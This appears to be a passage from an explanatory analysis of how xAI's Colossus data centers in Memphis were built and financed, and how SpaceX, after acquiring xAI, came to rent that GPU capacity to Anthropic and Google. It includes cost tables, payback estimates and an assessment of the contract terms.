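Oracle and xAI kept doing business, first under xAI's existing rental and then under the Grok agreement of June 2025. Insurance Journal still listed xAI, along with OpenAI, as one of Oracle's AI clients in March 2026. Neither company has said how much xAI now spends with Oracle.

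## How xAI went from renting servers to renting them out

xAI kept buying GPUs after the first 100,000 were working in Memphis. By February 17, 2025, the day it released Grok 3, Colossus 1 held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Work on Colossus 2 began within weeks. In July 2025 xAI put 30,000 newer Blackwell chips into Colossus 1, which left the older site with three kinds of GPU.

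Epoch AI estimates what all this cost to build:

| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $5.3 billion | – | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | $10.5 billion | – | $10.5 billion |
| November 2025 | $12.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $22.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $12.9 billion | $18.6 billion | $31.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion | $48.7 billion |

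Colossus 2 has grown since June, and Epoch AI projected in August that it would reach $58 billion in early 2027.

### Paying for the chips

xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, on top of the $6 billion from that May. Together the two rounds would not quite have paid for Colossus 1. In the summer of 2025 the company raised another $10 billion, half of it debt.

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging up to $20 billion for Colossus 2 through a separate company, which would raise money from investors and lenders, buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. xAI would again be renting GPUs, but it would house them in its own building. The chips would be collateral for the lenders, and xAI could spread the cost over the lease.

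An owner has to pay up front and carries the risk that the chips sit idle or lose value. A tenant with a five-year contract also pays for idle GPUs, but it can leave when the contract ends, and the cloud provider is left with the old hardware.

In 2025, xAI had $3.2 billion of revenue and $12.7 billion of capital spending, according to Tunguz's *spacex s1 analysis*. The 2025 accounts include X, which xAI bought in March of that year, so they overstate xAI's own revenue. The operating loss rose to $6.4 billion from $1.6 billion in 2024, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing lists higher cloud computing costs among the main causes, which suggests that xAI was still renting a good deal of capacity while it built its own.

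The loss for the first quarter of 2026 was another $2.5 billion, and by then wear on xAI's own GPUs was one of the main reasons.

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk also controlled, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, in a stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The merger gave xAI access to the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, but Starlink's segment had earned $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI segment lost. SpaceX raised the rest from outside investors. SpaceX (2026) told investors on its August earnings call that it had raised $85.7 billion after costs by selling shares to the public in June 2026, then issued $25 billion of bonds, partly to repay a $20 billion bridge loan.

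### Anthropic, Google and Cursor

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI and developer of the Claude models, announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. It put the capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its paperwork for the share sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described an expanded agreement at $1.25 billion a month.

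That fee covers GPUs at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The amended filing describes about 325,000 across the two Memphis sites, so roughly 105,000 of them, about a third, must be at Colossus 2.

Google followed in June. It will pay $920 million a month, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by September 30. Google called the deal short-term "bridge capacity" to meet demand from its own customers.

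| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Months at full fee | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Monthly fee per GPU | about $3,850 | about $8,360 |
| Either side may leave | on 90 days' notice, after the first three months | on 90 days' notice, after December 31, 2026 |

In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply GPUs to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and to work with it on models. SpaceX also took an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had backed out. The purchase closed in August, so Cursor's use of the GPUs is now internal.

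### What the fee says about the cost of building

Anthropic's fee comes to $15 billion a year, and Colossus 1 cost about $12.9 billion to build. Put side by side, those figures suggest that the site pays for itself in about ten months. It does not, because part of the fee is for Colossus 2. SpaceX has not published the split, but there are three reasonable ways to estimate it:

- By number of GPUs, Colossus 1 has about two thirds of the total and earns $10.2 billion a year.
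- By computing capacity, it has about half, because the GPUs at Colossus 2 are newer and faster. It then earns about $7.6 billion.
- By price, it earns least. If Anthropic pays what Google pays for each GPU at Colossus 2, those 105,000 cost it $878 million a month. That leaves $372 million for Colossus 1, or about $4.5 billion a year.

At these rates, Colossus 1 would take between 15 months and nearly three years to earn back its cost, before expenses. The third estimate assumes that Google is renting chips of the same generation, which is likely but unconfirmed. That estimate also puts the rate for Colossus 1 at about $2.32 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the market price of an H100 in mid-2024. If that is right, xAI's older GPUs have held their rental value for two years, and xAI has so far lost little money from their ageing.

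A fairer comparison is between the whole fee and the cost of everything Anthropic is renting. Based on Epoch's estimate for the first cluster at Colossus 2, the other 105,000 GPUs cost about $8.7 billion, bringing the total to $21.6 billion. The fee covers that in about 17 months.

These sums leave out several things:

- **Electricity.** The rented equipment has about 570 MW of IT power. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, running it all year costs about $0.5 billion, plus cooling.
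- **Staff, repairs and interest.** SpaceX does not report these separately for the rented capacity.
- **Past use.** Some of the GPUs had been running for well over a year before Anthropic arrived, so they have less working life left.
- **Early cancellation.** The calculation assumes that Anthropic stays long enough.

SpaceX claims a better return on newer equipment. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. The Google contract supports his claim. Google will pay $11 billion a year, and Epoch's figures imply that the second cluster of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 cost about $9.5 billion. The fee would therefore cover the construction cost in a little over ten months, again before running costs.

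Anthropic now pays xAI's parent $10 billion every eight months, as much as xAI would have paid Oracle over several years. But Anthropic gets more than five times the computing capacity of the 100,000 H100s that Musk wanted in 2024, so the difference mostly reflects the industry's growth.

The first phase of Colossus, which is closer to what Oracle might have supplied, cost about $5.3 billion. Five years of electricity for 139 MW adds roughly $0.6 billion at the same assumed price, and staff and repairs would add more. If Oracle's $10 billion rental was for a machine of that size, owning was probably cheaper. Owning also meant xAI could later rent the GPUs to someone else.

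### How much of the money is certain

The two contracts together are worth about $75 billion if they run to full term. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calls that figure a ceiling, since either customer can leave on 90 days' notice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a much lower figure from SpaceX's second-quarter results: $14.1 billion in contracted sales under the cloud agreements signed that quarter.

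The gap makes sense if SpaceX counts only what the customers would owe if they left at the first opportunity. Anthropic could have given notice in August and left in November. Google can give notice in January 2027 and leave around the end of March.

Anthropic, July to November: 5 × $1.25 billion = $6.25 billion

Google, October to March: 6 × $0.92 billion = $5.52 billion

Cloud revenue already earned in the second quarter: $1.6 billion

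Total: about $13.4 billion

Google's reduced fees before October would bring the total closer to $14.1 billion, so less than a fifth of the $75 billion is guaranteed.

Either side can use the exit clause. SpaceX told investors that it could take capacity back for its own models if it needed to. With rents rising, it could also use the clause to ask for more. A cloud company that had borrowed heavily to build for one customer would normally want a longer commitment, because it would depend on that customer as Oracle depends on OpenAI.

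SpaceX depends on Anthropic in much the same way. One unnamed customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* presumes that customer is Anthropic. In the third quarter, the first at the full fee, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion, about half of the AI segment's revenue.

### Plans for 10 gigawatts and more

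SpaceX measures its capacity as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one draws, excluding cooling. It had 0.4 GW in June 2025, 1.0 GW in March 2026 and 1.4 GW in June 2026. By September 30 it had 1.7 GW, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Its target for the end of 2026 is more than 2 GW, which it would reach if it kept adding capacity at the pace of the last two quarters.

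The plans for 2027 are much larger. Musk said in August that SpaceX might have closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of that year. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported for SemiAnalysis, in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, that the company had raised its estimate to about 13 GW by November. They think the plan is possible. They counted 3.6 GW under construction and had identified sites for more than 9 GW, including land at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket base in Texas.

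To go from 2 GW to 10 GW in a year, SpaceX would have to add about 0.67 GW a month, nearly six times the roughly 0.12 GW a month it added between March and September 2026. xAI has missed similar targets before, though it still built faster than most.

Money may be a harder limit than construction. Colossus 2 had cost about $38 million per megawatt by June, and at that rate another 8 GW would cost around $300 billion. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June and spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter. Analysts expect its capital spending to reach $197 billion in 2028 and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Even that spending seems too low to build as fast as Musk plans, unless customers or leasing companies pay for many of the chips.

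The power supply is also uncertain. Musk said in August that he wanted far more power and cooling than his GPUs needed, because the GPUs are the expensive part and should not sit idle. But in November, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Musk controlled just over 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centers.

Demand looks less of a problem for now. SpaceX said in August that it had signed a further $6.7 billion of cloud business for the six months starting in October. On November 22, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Musk* that Musk had said Anthropic wanted another 10 GW from SpaceX, nearly six times the capacity SpaceX had installed at the end of September. Musk was describing what a customer wants, not a signed contract with a fixed term.

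### A success as a landlord, or a failure as a developer?

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, and say the Anthropic and Google deals made it the most profitable "neocloud," a company that specializes in renting out GPUs. This would mean that xAI's skill at building data centers, which it developed in Memphis to support its chatbot, turned out to be worth more than the chatbot.

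The third-quarter results support this case. AI revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter to $7.56 billion, and SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company. Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion of that, so rockets and AI together earned about $0.4 billion. The rocket business had been losing money, so the AI segment probably made a profit. In August, before these results, NPR's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quoted an analyst who said AI was "basically eating up" Starlink's profits. That no longer seems true of operating profit, but it is still true of cash because SpaceX is spending so much on construction.

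Skeptics ask why a company would build the world's largest training cluster to catch up with its competitors and then rent it to one of them. A possible reason is that xAI had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other data center campuses more than ten miles away, according to a Bloomberg report of June 12, 2026, cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Signals took too long to travel between the campuses, the network equipment at Colossus 1 was ageing, and its mix of Nvidia chips added to the difficulty. The newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

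All of this is plausible, because a slow link or an older chip can hold up all the other GPUs during training. xAI's fast expansion made the problem worse, since it bought whatever Nvidia was selling at the time.

Colossus 1 was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs when Grok 3 came out, so the headline on Constantin's article, that SpaceX "couldn't make the data centre work for Grok," goes too far. The reported trouble was in making the site part of a larger system. A tenant can use it by itself, or for inference (running finished models for users). Inference splits into many smaller jobs, so old and new chips can work separately.

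Grok's standing favors the skeptics. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two of those companies now rent servers from SpaceX. Musk told investors that Claude 4.5 had been "a shock to the system." His boldest claim for Grok was about Grok 5, which was not yet out and which he expected by the end of 2026. Grok is still a serious model. The Pentagon is a customer, and SpaceX says that use of Grok tripled after version 4.5 came out in July 2026.

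The share of capacity xAI keeps for itself is harder to interpret. The two Memphis sites have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's November figures. Anthropic has roughly 540,000, and Google has about 280,000 if it is renting Blackwell chips. That leaves a little over half for Grok, Cursor and other customers, so SpaceX has not given up on its own models. Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 when SpaceX filed its prospectus.

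The share will fall, however. Musk guessed that SpaceX would keep "maybe 10%" of the new capacity for training Grok. Ten percent of what the two sites have now would be about 175,000 H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. If SpaceX reaches 10 GW, 10% would be 1 GW, as much as the company had in total in March 2026. Renting to competitors could then pay for a much larger Grok cluster than xAI could have afforded alone, but those competitors would be training on far more capacity.

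So the favorable reading is right about the business so far, but owning the largest cluster did not put xAI ahead in models, as the skeptical reading points out. Whether the business lasts depends on its customers, who can leave within months. Anthropic has been able to give notice since August, though Musk says it wants more capacity. Google can first give notice in January 2027.
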